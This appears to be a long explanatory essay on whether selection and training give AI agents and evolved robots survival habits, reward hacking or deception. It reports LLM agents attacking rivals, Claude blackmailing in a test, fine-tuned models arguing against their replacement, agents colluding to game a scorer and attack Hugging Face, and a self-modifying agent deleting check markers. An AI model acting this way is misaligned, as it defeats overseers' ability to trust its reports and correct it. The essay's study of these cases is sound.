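| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

When the path to the treasure was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini kept to the task every time. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that models pick up survival habits from training on human text, because those habits are common in what people write about decisions and resources.

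The results are less consistent than we would expect if the models had a general survival instinct. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked its neighbour in half the trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but shared its energy with its starving neighbour in 83 percent of trials. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per result. If so, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five in six trials to one in six, and a difference at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

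Another problem with the poison test is that an agent may have stopped at the edge only because it judged that it could not fetch the treasure if it was dead. Agents that kept to the task in this test made less than half as much progress towards the treasure as they did on the safe path, probably because they died.

Masumori and Ikegami take GPT-4o's response to the word "game" as a sign that its earlier attacks reflected a genuine instinct. The result also fits the idea that the model was continuing a familiar kind of story and one sentence changed the genre. The prompts told agents that they could "attack and kill" and would "die", listed their parent and descendants, and asked for their "thoughts and feelings". One agent apologized when announcing its attack. Boudry gives a similar explanation for a test in which Claude blackmailed a fictional company's new technology chief. He thinks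 every detail of the plot pointed towards blackmail. Anthropic's researchers, quoted in the Ars Technica article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, likewise think Claude treated such prompts as "the beginning of a dramatic story".

Training experiments can test more directly whether text produces these dispositions. *Alignment Pretraining* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI, then gave each model thousands of dilemmas with one good and one bad option. The model trained on ordinary text chose the bad option 45 percent of the time. Removing most text about AI lowered this to 31 percent, adding stories about badly behaved AIs raised it to 51 percent, and adding stories about well-behaved AIs lowered it to 9 percent.

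A model that picked at random would score 50 percent, so 45 percent is weak evidence of a bad disposition. The fall to 9 percent is much stronger evidence that stories can shape a model's choices, especially since the rate also fell, from 40 to 6 percent, on questions for which the researchers had written no stories. But they filtered out writing about machines and left in writing about people, so the experiment did not test whether models pick up survival habits from humans.

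Training on a small amount of text about a model's own existence can be enough to make it argue for its own preservation. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on short answers that treated the model's continued operation as valuable, for instance because a shutdown would lose unfinished work. The models then argued against their replacement in longer conversations. One conversation scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, although the model neither refused to cooperate nor deceived anyone.

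Training can also remove such behaviour, as Drexler would expect. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of trials, whereas Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have never done so in the same test. The behaviour can still do harm before it is removed. Boudry himself advises against giving today's agents unrestricted access to email and bank accounts, because role-play can have the same effects as deception.

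### Breaking limits without a wish to survive

In July 2026, OpenAI gave a large number of agents computer-security tasks, some of which were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. METR found that the agents knew the attack was outside their assignment. They mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could get it to pass them on tasks they could not do.

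Nobody had bred these agents to survive, and many did not act as if survival mattered. Some ran experiments to help the others even though this was likely to ruin their own chances, and several crashed or ended their own runs in the process. Other agents recruited volunteers for this work, often those with little of their budget left.

METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. The agents may have worked out that cheating would help with their task, or they may have acquired a habit of cheating from earlier rewards. Either explanation is compatible with Zador and LeCun's claim that AI has no survival instinct, but the agents' behaviour is a counterexample to their further inference that robots "will remain under our command".

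## Does selection for a task produce what the designer meant?

Engineers have bred programs and robots for particular tasks since the 1990s, and their results test these arguments more directly than dogs, hens or chess computers can. In the experiments below, people wrote the fitness function and controlled all the copying, but many of the agents still did something their designers had not wanted.

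*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects some of the most striking cases, as told by the researchers who ran the experiments.

### Creatures that fell instead of walking

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims wanted to evolve virtual creatures that could walk. Each creature had a body made of connected blocks and a small neural network that moved its joints, and both could mutate. Sims scored the creatures by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for legs or snakelike movements, but the creatures became tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some somersaulted to get further.

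Falling scores well because a tower moves sideways as it topples. If a uniform tower 10 metres tall falls without slipping, its centre ends up 5 metres from where it started, averaging 0.5 metres per second over the ten seconds. A tower twice as tall scores twice as much. A creature with the beginnings of legs might crawl 2 metres in that time and score only 0.2, so selection would favour height over legs. Sims solved this by giving each creature time to collapse before measuring its speed.

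Peter Krcah, who later bred similar creatures for jumping, had to revise his scoring more than once. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the winner was a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then measured how high a creature raised the block that had started closest to the ground, so a motionless tower would gain nothing from its height. Some of the new creatures scored almost ten times as high as before, but they did so without jumping. They were long poles with a few large blocks on top, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung their feet into the air.

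Both men had chosen scores that would have ranked ordinary walkers and jumpers correctly. The scores failed on bodies that neither man had imagined.

### Mistakes in simulators and tests

A fitness function can also be reasonable while the software that calculates it contains an error. When Sims bred creatures for swimming, his simulator calculated their movements in small time steps, with errors that grew when a body part moved very fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts and shot through the water at impossible speeds. Some creatures bred for jumping knocked two of their own corners together, which triggered a fault in the collision software and threw them into the air.

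In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software for stopping aircraft that land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software controls the pressure on the drums. Feldt's score rewarded stopping the plane with little stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. He expected this to take many generations, but programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does. The simulator therefore recorded no force on the pilot, though a real pilot would have been in great danger.

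GenProg repairs faulty programs by mutating them and scoring each version by how many tests it passes. In one experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the numbers it returned were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and because of a flaw in the tests, every program then got a perfect score. The researchers still controlled which programs were copied, but they could no longer use the score to tell good programs from bad ones.

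### How often selection goes wrong

We cannot estimate from these stories how often selection fails. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, without counting the experiments that went as planned. But some failures also go unreported, because, as Lehman (2019) points out in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, experimenters tend to see a bad fitness function as their own mistake, fix it before the final experiment and leave it out of the published paper.

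In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) examined 600 runs of systems in which a language model rewrites programs and the high-scoring programs become parents. They checked whether the best program from each run did its job.

| Task | Shortcut that the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 300 database transactions | Schedule only 3 of them | 3 of 120 |
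| Plan a data broadcast | Send no data | 2 of 113 |
| Plan a data broadcast | Misreport the cost | 2 of 113 |
| Manage requests to a language model | Answer 2% of them | 22 of 120 |
| Pack circles into a square | None | 0 of 120 |
| Spread points inside a triangle | None | 0 of 120 |

A failure in 3 of 120 runs may seem unimportant, but people who evolve programs often run the search many times and keep only the best result. If each run has a 2.5 percent chance of finding a shortcut that outscores every honest program, the chance that at least one of 40 runs will find it is:

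1 − 0.975⁴⁰ ≈ 0.64

On the scheduling task, one search method appeared to do five times as well as a language model that wrote programs without evolution, but its advantage fell to 2 percent after Oved and colleagues excluded the shortcut.

Selection also spreads a shortcut within a run. In the worst scheduling run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used the same shortcut. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a defence in which a separate AI agent inspects each program and bars any it suspects of using a shortcut from becoming parents.

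The rates in the table depend heavily on the task and the scorer. The scorers for the circles and the points checked the finished arrangement directly, and Oved and colleagues found no shortcuts in those 240 runs. The language model matters too, since 118 scheduling runs with a different model produced none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) therefore warns against combining such figures into a single rate of reward hacking.

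### Five kinds of failure

Lehman's 2019 paper sorts failures of evolved agents into five kinds, using a classification that Dario Amodei and others had proposed for AI accidents in general. The paper's main example is a robot evolved to clean an office.

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score without achieving the designer's goal. A robot that earns points for each mess it cleans might make new messes to clean. The falling creatures, the aircraft software and the empty list are all examples of reward hacking.

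A *negative side effect* is harm that an agent causes while achieving its goal, such as breaking a vase on the way to clean up a spill. Evolved agents have rarely caused such harm, but Lehman attributes this to their surroundings. Most operate in simulated arenas that contain only walls and whatever the task requires, so there is nothing valuable to break.

*Safe exploration* concerns harm done during the search. Even if the fitness function penalises breaking vases, some robots may have to break one before selection can remove them. A small mutation can also make a safe controller dangerous, which matters much more when the robot is physical.

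*Scalable oversight* is the problem of judging many agents when accurate judgments take a lot of time or effort. Testing a carpet for dirt after every trial might take too long, but if the designer only glanced at the room, robots that hid the dirt under a rug would do well.

*Distributional shift* occurs when an agent meets conditions that were absent during selection. B1's failure when its designer moved the lamp is an example, as are other cases in which an agent pursues a proxy. Lehman and colleagues describe a physical example, an electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved to tell two signals apart. The circuit worked perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory.

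Designers can often catch reward hacking by watching the agents instead of reading their scores. Anyone who saw Sims's creatures could tell that they weren't walking. Watching would not have revealed the problem with B1 or Thompson's circuit, because both did their tasks properly until conditions changed.

### Evolved designs that did the job

An unexpected solution can also be a good one. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved real robots with two wheels and two light sensors, similar to those in the docking example, and rewarded them for reaching a light. They wondered whether evolution would produce the textbook solution, in which each sensor drives the opposite wheel, but many of the robots instead spun towards the light in loops. Spinning worked at higher speeds than the textbook solution, was less affected by small differences between robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck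 in a corner, although it looked inefficient.

Evolved programs have also contributed to mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to mutate programs. Across 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several.

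Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited scorers that only approximated the intended condition. For example, suppose it has to find a function that is positive everywhere, but the scorer tests only whole numbers. The function cos(2π*x*) would pass because it equals 1 at every whole number, although it drops to −1 halfway between them. They concluded that the scorer's design strongly affected the quality of the results.

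For robots, the hardest part is often moving from the simulator to the real world. In *Crossing the Reality Gap*, Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013) evolved gaits for a four-legged robot and scored them by the distance covered in ten seconds. The best gaits averaged 1,294 mm in simulation but only 411 mm on the real robot. Many of them depended on how the feet slipped, which the simulator modelled badly. An engineer who knew this would avoid such gaits, but a score based only on simulated distance does not penalise them.

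Mouret and colleagues then tested 5,500 gaits both in simulation and on the robot, and found many that worked well in both. To find such gaits with fewer physical tests, they had the computer select for both the distance traveled in simulation and a prediction of how closely the real robot would match the simulation. Every 20 generations, they tried the most unusual gait on the real robot and used the result to improve the prediction. About ten physical tests were enough to produce gaits that performed similarly in both settings and better on the real robot than those from any other method they tried. This is also a practical answer to scalable oversight, because a few physical tests corrected thousands of simulated ones.

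In *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015), Duarte, Costa and colleagues evolved controllers for a swarm of up to ten small boats. They wanted the boats to travel to a point, spread out, gather together and monitor an area without a central computer. The controllers evolved entirely in simulation but performed about as well on real boats in open water. The boats also completed a longer mission to measure water temperatures.

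Duarte and colleagues based the simulated boats' movements on measurements of a real one. They also added errors to the sensors and motors, simulated water currents, and averaged each controller's score over ten trials with different starting positions and between five and ten boats. This variation makes it harder for a controller to succeed by relying on a quirk of the simulator. Suppose one controller scores 100 when the current has exactly one strength and 0 otherwise, while a more robust controller always scores 60. The first controller wins if every trial uses that strength, but averages only 20 if just two trials in ten use it.

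However, varied trials do not correct a bad measure of success. If Sims had tested his creatures on different slopes and surfaces, tall ones would still have fallen over, so he had to change what he measured. Variation also protects only against the differences that the designer includes. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) notes that evolving robots entirely in physical trials avoids simulator errors, but that a robot may still behave differently outside the place where it evolved.

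### Agents that rewrite their own code

In all these experiments, the agents had no part in designing their successors, but agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) do. The system is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical AI that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impractical, so the Darwin version tries out changes and measures the results.

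The process starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed, but the agent can rewrite the software around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scorers have a better chance, as do agents with few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
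2. The parent's logs from earlier tests provide the material for proposing a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes the new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

Keeping weaker agents in the archive helped. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored below their own parents, and a version of the system that always modified the latest agent did worse.

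After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20.0 to 50.0 percent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The successful changes included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing the best.

Some of these improvements carried over to other tasks. The agent selected on SWE-bench solved 28.9 percent of Polyglot tasks, almost as many as the agent selected on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The agent selected on Polyglot solved 24.5 percent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 percent for the original agent.

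Zhang and colleagues also used the system to fix a fault in its agents. The language model sometimes wrote a convincing report of a test that it had never run. To detect this, their software added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, it was imitating a tool's output. The researchers scored agents from 0 to 2 on how well they avoided this fault. One agent made real progress and scored 1.67. Another removed the markers, against instructions, and scored a perfect 2 because the check could no longer detect the fault.

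Zhang and colleagues do not establish whether the model meant to defeat the check. The new code recorded tool use in a different format, which could have been a careless attempt to tidy the logs. But they had hidden the checking code from the agents and report that such cheating was more common when the agents could see it, so some agents probably used what they knew about the check. Either way, the cheating agent scored higher than the one that had made real progress. Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, explains in its summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, that the researchers caught the problem because the archive records every change.

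Although the agents wrote their own mutations, this was still breeder selection, as Boudry pointed out. People had set the benchmarks, the rule for picking parents and the conditions for entering the archive, and the agents could not change these or add extra copies of themselves. If agents could edit the rule for picking parents, one that made itself a parent more often could spread even with a poor score.

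Zhang and colleagues left that possibility for future work, but newer systems have relaxed other restrictions. *Hyperagents* (2026) lets agents change how they propose improvements. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) also evolves the evaluators that score the agents, although a new evaluator must first pass a check against independent evidence. With that check, people still control what is selected for, as breeders do, provided that agents cannot tamper with it as one did with the markers.

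### Performance, generalisation and correction

Most of these experiments test performance and generalisation. Sims's first creatures scored highly but did not perform the task, because they never walked. Mouret's gaits worked in simulation but failed on the real robot, while Duarte's controllers both performed and generalised. The results count against the idea that controlling which agents are copied is enough to get the intended behaviour, but they also show that designers can get it with a good measure and sufficiently varied trials.

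The experiments provide much less evidence about whether agents would accept correction. Sims could change the fitness function whenever he liked, and his creatures could not resist because they had no way to detect him or affect his software. Their compliance is therefore little evidence about agents that can. Lehman and colleagues also describe a population of self-copying programs that stopped copying themselves when a researcher tested them, which needs separate discussion.

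The program that deleted the answer files and the agent that removed the markers come closer to being uncorrectable, because both damaged what people would have used to notice a fault. Neither is known to have resisted correction once people noticed.

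## When do evolved robots deceive or help one another?

Sims's walkers and Thompson's circuit earned their scores alone, so they had no others to deceive or help. Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness concerns agents that live among others and compete with them. Starting in 2007, the roboticist Dario Floreano, the biologist Laurent Keller and their colleagues in Lausanne bred robots in groups to study how selection affects such agents. In most of these experiments they varied how closely related the robots in a group were, and in the first they also varied whether they selected individuals or whole groups.

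### Signals near food and poison

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) simulated colonies of ten robots in an arena three metres square. A food source and a poison source stood near opposite corners. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. Each robot could also turn on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no penalty, but attracting other robots to the food could lower a robot's score, because only eight fitted around it and they sometimes pushed each other away.

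A robot's genome held 30 weights, which connected its sensors to its two tracks and its light. The weights started random, so the blue light meant nothing at first. Floreano and colleagues bred a population of 100 colonies for 500 generations in four ways. A colony contained either ten clones or ten unrelated robots, and the parents of the next generation were either the best 200 individuals or all the members of the best 20 colonies. The researchers ran each version 20 times, and another 20 times with the blue lights disabled, to see whether signalling helped.

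| Colony members | Parents | Colony performance with lights | What evolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Best colonies | Better | Useful signals at the food or the poison |
| Clones | Best individuals | Better | Useful signals, but less dependable at the poison |
| Unrelated | Best colonies | Better | Useful signals, but less dependable at the poison |
| Unrelated | Best individuals | Worse | Misleading lights away from the food |

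Either shared genes or colony selection was enough to make the signals useful. Under colony selection, a robot that guided others to the food raised its colony's average performance, which improved its own chance of becoming a parent. Among clones, a robot that lost its place at the food was replaced by one with the same genes.

Even the most cooperative robots did not always find the best way to communicate. With clones and colony selection, robots lit up near the food in 12 runs and near the poison in the other eight. The food signal worked better, averaging a score of about 260 compared with 197, but no run switched signals in the last 200 generations. A colony that changed its signal would have misled its own members until their responses changed too.

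The unrelated robots selected as individuals tended to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of 20 runs they were attracted to blue light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction began by accident. When robots flash at random but gather at the food, the area around the food becomes the bluest part of the arena, so following blue light leads robots to food. Once the others follow it, a robot can gain by flashing somewhere else, which thins the crowd at the food. The robots' attraction to blue light weakened over the last 200 generations, as expected if this explanation is right.

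A controller with 30 weights does not represent what other robots believe, so this is deception only in the biological sense that the signal misleads others to the sender's benefit. Even so, these colonies performed worse than colonies whose lights did not work.

### How competing robots came to hide the food

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) followed the competitive case generation by generation in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*. They again bred 100 groups of ten unrelated robots for 500 generations, selecting the best individuals, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

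To measure how much the blue light revealed, they ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to darkest and recorded which one contained the food. If *p*₁ is the proportion of the time that the food was in the brightest quarter, *p*₂ the proportion for the second brightest, and so on, then:

*H* = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + *p*₂ ln *p*₂ + *p*₃ ln *p*₃ + *p*₄ ln *p*₄)

information = (ln 4 − *H*) / ln 4

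The result is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if the light always shows which quarter the food is in. In the experiment, the average rose to 0.12 by generation 16. A robot would get this value if, for example, the food were in the brightest quarter 52 percent of the time and in each of the others 16 percent of the time.

The robots flashed at random, but once they had become good at finding food, their lights inadvertently revealed its position. Selection then favoured robots that stayed dark at the food, and the information their lights gave about its position fell sharply between generations 16 and 46. After generation 52, robots were less likely to light up near the food than near the poison.

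However, the robots never completely stopped giving away information. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent of them never lit up near the food, but 11.2 percent lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues explain that concealing the food helps a robot only if others respond to its light. As the light became less informative, the robots responded to it less, so lighting up near the food did a robot less harm. Selection against lighting up therefore weakened until new mutations balanced it.

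Lehman and colleagues report two further tactics from this research. In some cases, when robots had come to treat blue as a sign of food, competitors evolved to light up at the poison. Other robots still lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where the rest could not see them. The account of the second tactic comes from a personal communication, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements.

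A follow-up, *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010), compared five levels of relatedness, from strangers to clones, with 30 populations at each level. The best individuals were always selected. More closely related robots performed better, and their lights indicated the food more reliably. Among robots that could not see blue light, relatedness made no significant difference to performance, which suggests that the signals caused the improvement.

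The frequency of the robots' light signals was a poor guide to their reliability. Populations that used their lights more performed better when the robots were clones but worse when they were strangers. Someone who only counted the signals could therefore have mistaken a deceptive population for a communicative one.

### Hamilton's rule

The robots in these experiments could help one another only by signalling. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes another experiment, in which groups of ten robots the size of sugar cubes pushed tokens towards a white wall. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned one point for every robot in the group.

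When there were only large tokens, robots evolved to work together to push them in all 20 runs. Floreano and Keller call this cooperation, because it benefits the helper as well as the others. When there were both large and small tokens, unrelated robots specialised in small ones, while clones mostly pushed large ones. The clones' behaviour was altruism, because each robot could have earned more for itself by pushing small tokens.

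In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton published the rule that explains the gazelle's warning. If *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to those it helps and *r* how closely they are related, altruism should spread when:

*rb* > *c*

*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested this prediction on groups of eight simulated robots. A robot that pushed a food item to the wall could either keep the reward or give it up so that the other seven shared a reward. One output of the robot's neural network determined the choice, and all 33 of the network's weights could mutate.

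Suppose a robot gets 1 point for keeping an item (*c* = 1), while sharing it gives the others 4 points in total (*b* = 4). In a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, the chance that two robots picked at random are clones of each other is 7/8 × 6/7 = 0.75. On average, 0.75 × 4 = 3 of the shared points therefore go to robots with the giver's genome. This is more than the 1 point the giver gives up, so sharing should spread.

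Even with the same rewards, the prediction changes with how related the robots are. If the group consists of three clones of one robot, three of another and two of a third, *r* is 0.25. The benefit, weighted by relatedness, is then 0.25 × 4 = 1, which equals the cost, so selection should favour neither choice. Among unrelated robots, *r* is 0 and sharing should die out.

Waibel and colleagues tested five levels of relatedness (*r*) with five ratios of cost to benefit (*c*/*b*). For each of the 25 combinations, they bred 20 populations of 200 groups for 500 generations. Robots started out sharing about half of their items. Sharing rose to a high level when *r* was greater than *c*/*b* and fell to a low level when *r* was smaller. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed close to one half, but the populations diverged, as we would expect if selection favored neither more nor less sharing.

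Hamilton's rule fit the results very well, even though the robots broke some of its usual assumptions. Hamilton originally assumed that selection was weak, but many single mutations changed a robot's performance by more than a quarter. The effects of about 59 percent of the tested mutations also depended on the robot's other genes.

But the experiment was designed to satisfy another assumption, that the benefit of sharing an item is the same however many other robots share. Waibel and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue in nature, where one animal's help may be worth more if others help too.

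Robots can evolve to avoid helping unrelated partners. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes pairs of robots that could not remember past encounters. In all ten runs with unrelated partners, the robots became good at finding food but rarely helped each other. The best robots helped less often than they did by chance when their partner was invisible, so they were actively avoiding helping.

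### Shared genes do not guarantee cooperation

Hamilton's rule predicts whether selection will favour a helpful act once it appears, but some helpful acts are unlikely to appear in the first place. *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate* describes robots that could hunt either hares, which one robot could catch alone, or stags, which required cooperation. Even when every robot was paired with a clone, a population of hare hunters evolved to hunt stags together in only four of 30 runs.

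Communication faces a similar obstacle, because a signal is useless if nobody responds, and there is no reason to respond until somebody signals. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, bred teams of two identical simulated robots and scored them as a team, which should favour honest signals. The robots had to find a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it, and their score was the fraction of time they spent on it.

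In one run, the robots signalled when they were on the food. In another, they signalled almost constantly while off it, as a beacon to their partner, and in a third they did not signal. All three runs scored between 0.57 and 0.60. When Montes-Gonzalez evolved new teams in a larger arena, the same three strategies appeared, but teams that signalled on the food scored 0.55, silent teams 0.39 and teams that used the beacon 0.23. Robots with a compass that pointed to the food scored 0.93 and stopped signalling.

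Three runs per condition are too few to show how often communication evolves. But a designer who wanted a team of robots to share information could not rely on shared genes and a shared score alone. The receiver must also lack the information, and even then the robots in some runs may evolve no signal or a poor one.

### Programs that rarely steal

In all these robot experiments, researchers decided which robots to copy. Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) removed that control in *Tapes Together Strong*, a very small example of ecosystem selection. They started with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code, and let the programs copy themselves without scoring them.

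In each round, every program receives 24 units of energy and is paired with another. The two programs sit side by side in a shared memory, where each can change the other's code. Every instruction uses one unit, and the program with more energy is more likely to execute the next instruction. There is no command for reproduction, so a program can copy itself only by writing its code over its partner's. Programs that could do this arose from the random bytes.

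A program can also steal. In the main experiments, the thief received 80 percent of the energy its partner lost, and the rest disappeared. Stealing remained rare even though it gave a program an immediate advantage. Partners also met at random and could not remember earlier encounters, which makes cooperation difficult.

One reason may be that a greedy thief runs out of energy before it can reproduce. Suppose a program needs 11 steps to copy itself and steals *d* units at each step. Each step uses one unit and destroys a fifth of what the program steals, so the total energy required is:

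11 × (1 + 0.2*d*)

The two partners start with 48 units between them. If *d* is 16, the thief needs 46.2 units and has barely enough to finish. If *d* is 32, it needs 81.4 and fails. Consistent with this, in a test without mutations, thieves did much worse when they stole 32 units at a time than when they stole 16.

However, starvation cannot be the whole explanation. Jha and colleagues also did a larger set of runs in which they made stealing easier to evolve. Thieves made up 31 percent of the population when they took 16 units at a time, 8 percent when they took 24, and 30 percent when they took 64. The share of thieves also didn't depend clearly on how much energy was lost in each theft.

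Whether thieves or cooperators spread may also depend on the order of events. In a simplified model, a thief that meets a cooperator gains 3.5 units of energy and the cooperator loses 2. The one with more energy is more likely to copy itself over the other. If both start with 10 units and the contest depends on their energy after the theft, the thief's chance of winning is 13.5/21.5, or about 63 percent. If the contest depends on their energy before the theft, each has a 50 percent chance, because the stolen energy comes too late to affect that encounter. Thieves took over the model population under the first rule and cooperators under the second. When the order could also evolve, cooperators took over unless two thieves could both gain energy by stealing from each other, and even then cooperators kept a substantial share of the population.

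These results are evidence against the claim that unsupervised selection always favours taking as much as possible from others, but they are not evidence that it produces harmless agents. Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not steal energy while copying itself, but such a program still reproduces by erasing its partner's code, which would harm a person in the partner's position.

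The result also depends on the rules of the world. When some places supplied much more energy than others, populations whose programs met random partners degenerated into simpler programs with little energy, while those whose programs interacted only with neighbours did well. In another version, where the program with more energy always ran first and each theft took 16 units of energy, stealing spread through much of the population.

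Jha and colleagues also gave the programs energy for doing arithmetic. A program could solve a solo problem, which rewarded only itself, or a joint problem, which rewarded its partner too. Two programs that both solved the joint problem each got more energy than two that both solved the solo problem, but a program got still more by solving the solo problem while its partner solved the joint one. When energy was scarce, the programs mostly evolved to solve the joint problem. As free energy became more plentiful, they solved fewer problems of either kind.

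### From other robots to designers

The same evolutionary algorithm produced both the deceptive robots and the honest ones, so artificial evolution does not inevitably lead to deceit or sacrifice. When unrelated robots competed, they evolved roughly as Hendrycks predicts, although people controlled all the copying. Robots that shared genes or were selected as colonies evolved to help each other to their own disadvantage.

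But the robots deceived and helped only other robots. The computer calculated each robot's score directly from how long it spent at the food. A robot could mislead a competitor by flashing its blue light, but the flashing could not add to the time the computer recorded for it at the food. The robots therefore could not gain by deceiving their designers. Agents could gain this way if their scores depended on signals they controlled, as happens when people judge agents by what they say.

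The robots' altruism does not automatically extend to designers either, because *r* is 0 between a person and a robot. However, a designer who controls the score can reward helping. If Waibel and colleagues had given a robot 2 points for sharing an item and 1 for keeping it, sharing would have gained the robot a point, and the behavior would have spread even among unrelated robots. Floreano and Keller would call this cooperation, not altruism. It would also depend on the designer continuing to control which robots reproduce. If the designer stopped giving the extra point, robots already bred to share would keep sharing, but selection would gradually remove the habit from their descendants.

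There is a good case for using clones and selecting whole teams when a task needs teamwork. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* argues that a swarm does better at its user's objective when each robot's interest is more closely aligned with the group's welfare. But robots that cooperate well with each other may not cooperate with a technician. If technicians regularly removed robots from a colony of clones, and each removal lowered the colony's score, a robot could help its colony by lighting up when a technician approached, so that the others could flee. Colony selection would favour this signal for the same reason it would favour lighting up at the poison.

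## Would evolved minds share biological flaws?

People misjudge their own abilities, get frightened and angry, and suffer. Natural selection produced human brains, so a designer who breeds artificial minds might get the same flaws along with the intelligence. That depends on whether each flaw is an accident of animal history or something selection would produce again.

### When a false belief pays

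False beliefs lead to bad decisions, so we might expect selection to remove them. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, describe a mathematical model in which it often does the opposite. Two individuals find a resource worth *r*. If only one claims it, that one gets it for nothing. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one takes the resource. An individual's average gain is:

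*p*<sub>W</sub>(*r* − *c*) − *p*<sub>L</sub>*c* + *p*<sub>O</sub>*r*

Here *p*<sub>W</sub> is the chance of winning a fight, *p*<sub>L</sub> the chance of losing one and *p*<sub>O</sub> the chance of getting the resource unopposed. Individuals claim the resource when they believe they are stronger than their rival, but they can't judge the rival's strength exactly.

Suppose a robot of strength 5 competes for batteries worth 10 units of energy. Half of its rivals have strength 4 and half have strength 6. Every robot is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its opponent's strength by 2, but the rivals know their own strength. The table shows the robot's average energy gain per meeting.

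| What the robot believes its strength is | A fight costs 2 | A fight costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.25 | −2.5 |
| 5 (correct) | 3.25 | −6.25 |
| 7 | 5.5 | −8.75 |

To this robot, a rival of strength 4 looks like either a 2 or a 6. A robot that knows its own strength gives up half of the batteries it could win from weaker rivals, while one that believes its strength is 7 claims them all. Against a rival of strength 6, which looks like a 4 or an 8, both claim the battery half the time, so the false belief does no harm there. If robots use energy to copy themselves and lose little by fighting, the false belief will spread.

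Accurate beliefs would not return once the false one had taken over. If a fight used up 2 units and every rival overrated itself by 2, a robot with a correct belief would average 1.75 units, compared with 4 for a robot that overrated itself by 2. A robot that overrated itself by 4 would average only 3.5, so exaggeration helps only up to a point.

In Johnson and Fowler's basic model, everyone becomes overconfident if the resource is worth more than one and a half times the cost of a fight, and underconfident if it is worth less than a third of that cost. In between, overconfidence and underconfidence can coexist, and accurate beliefs can also persist if individuals judge their rivals well enough. When errors vary continuously in size, accurate beliefs are stable at only one ratio of benefit to cost. Greater uncertainty about rivals makes the favoured bias larger.

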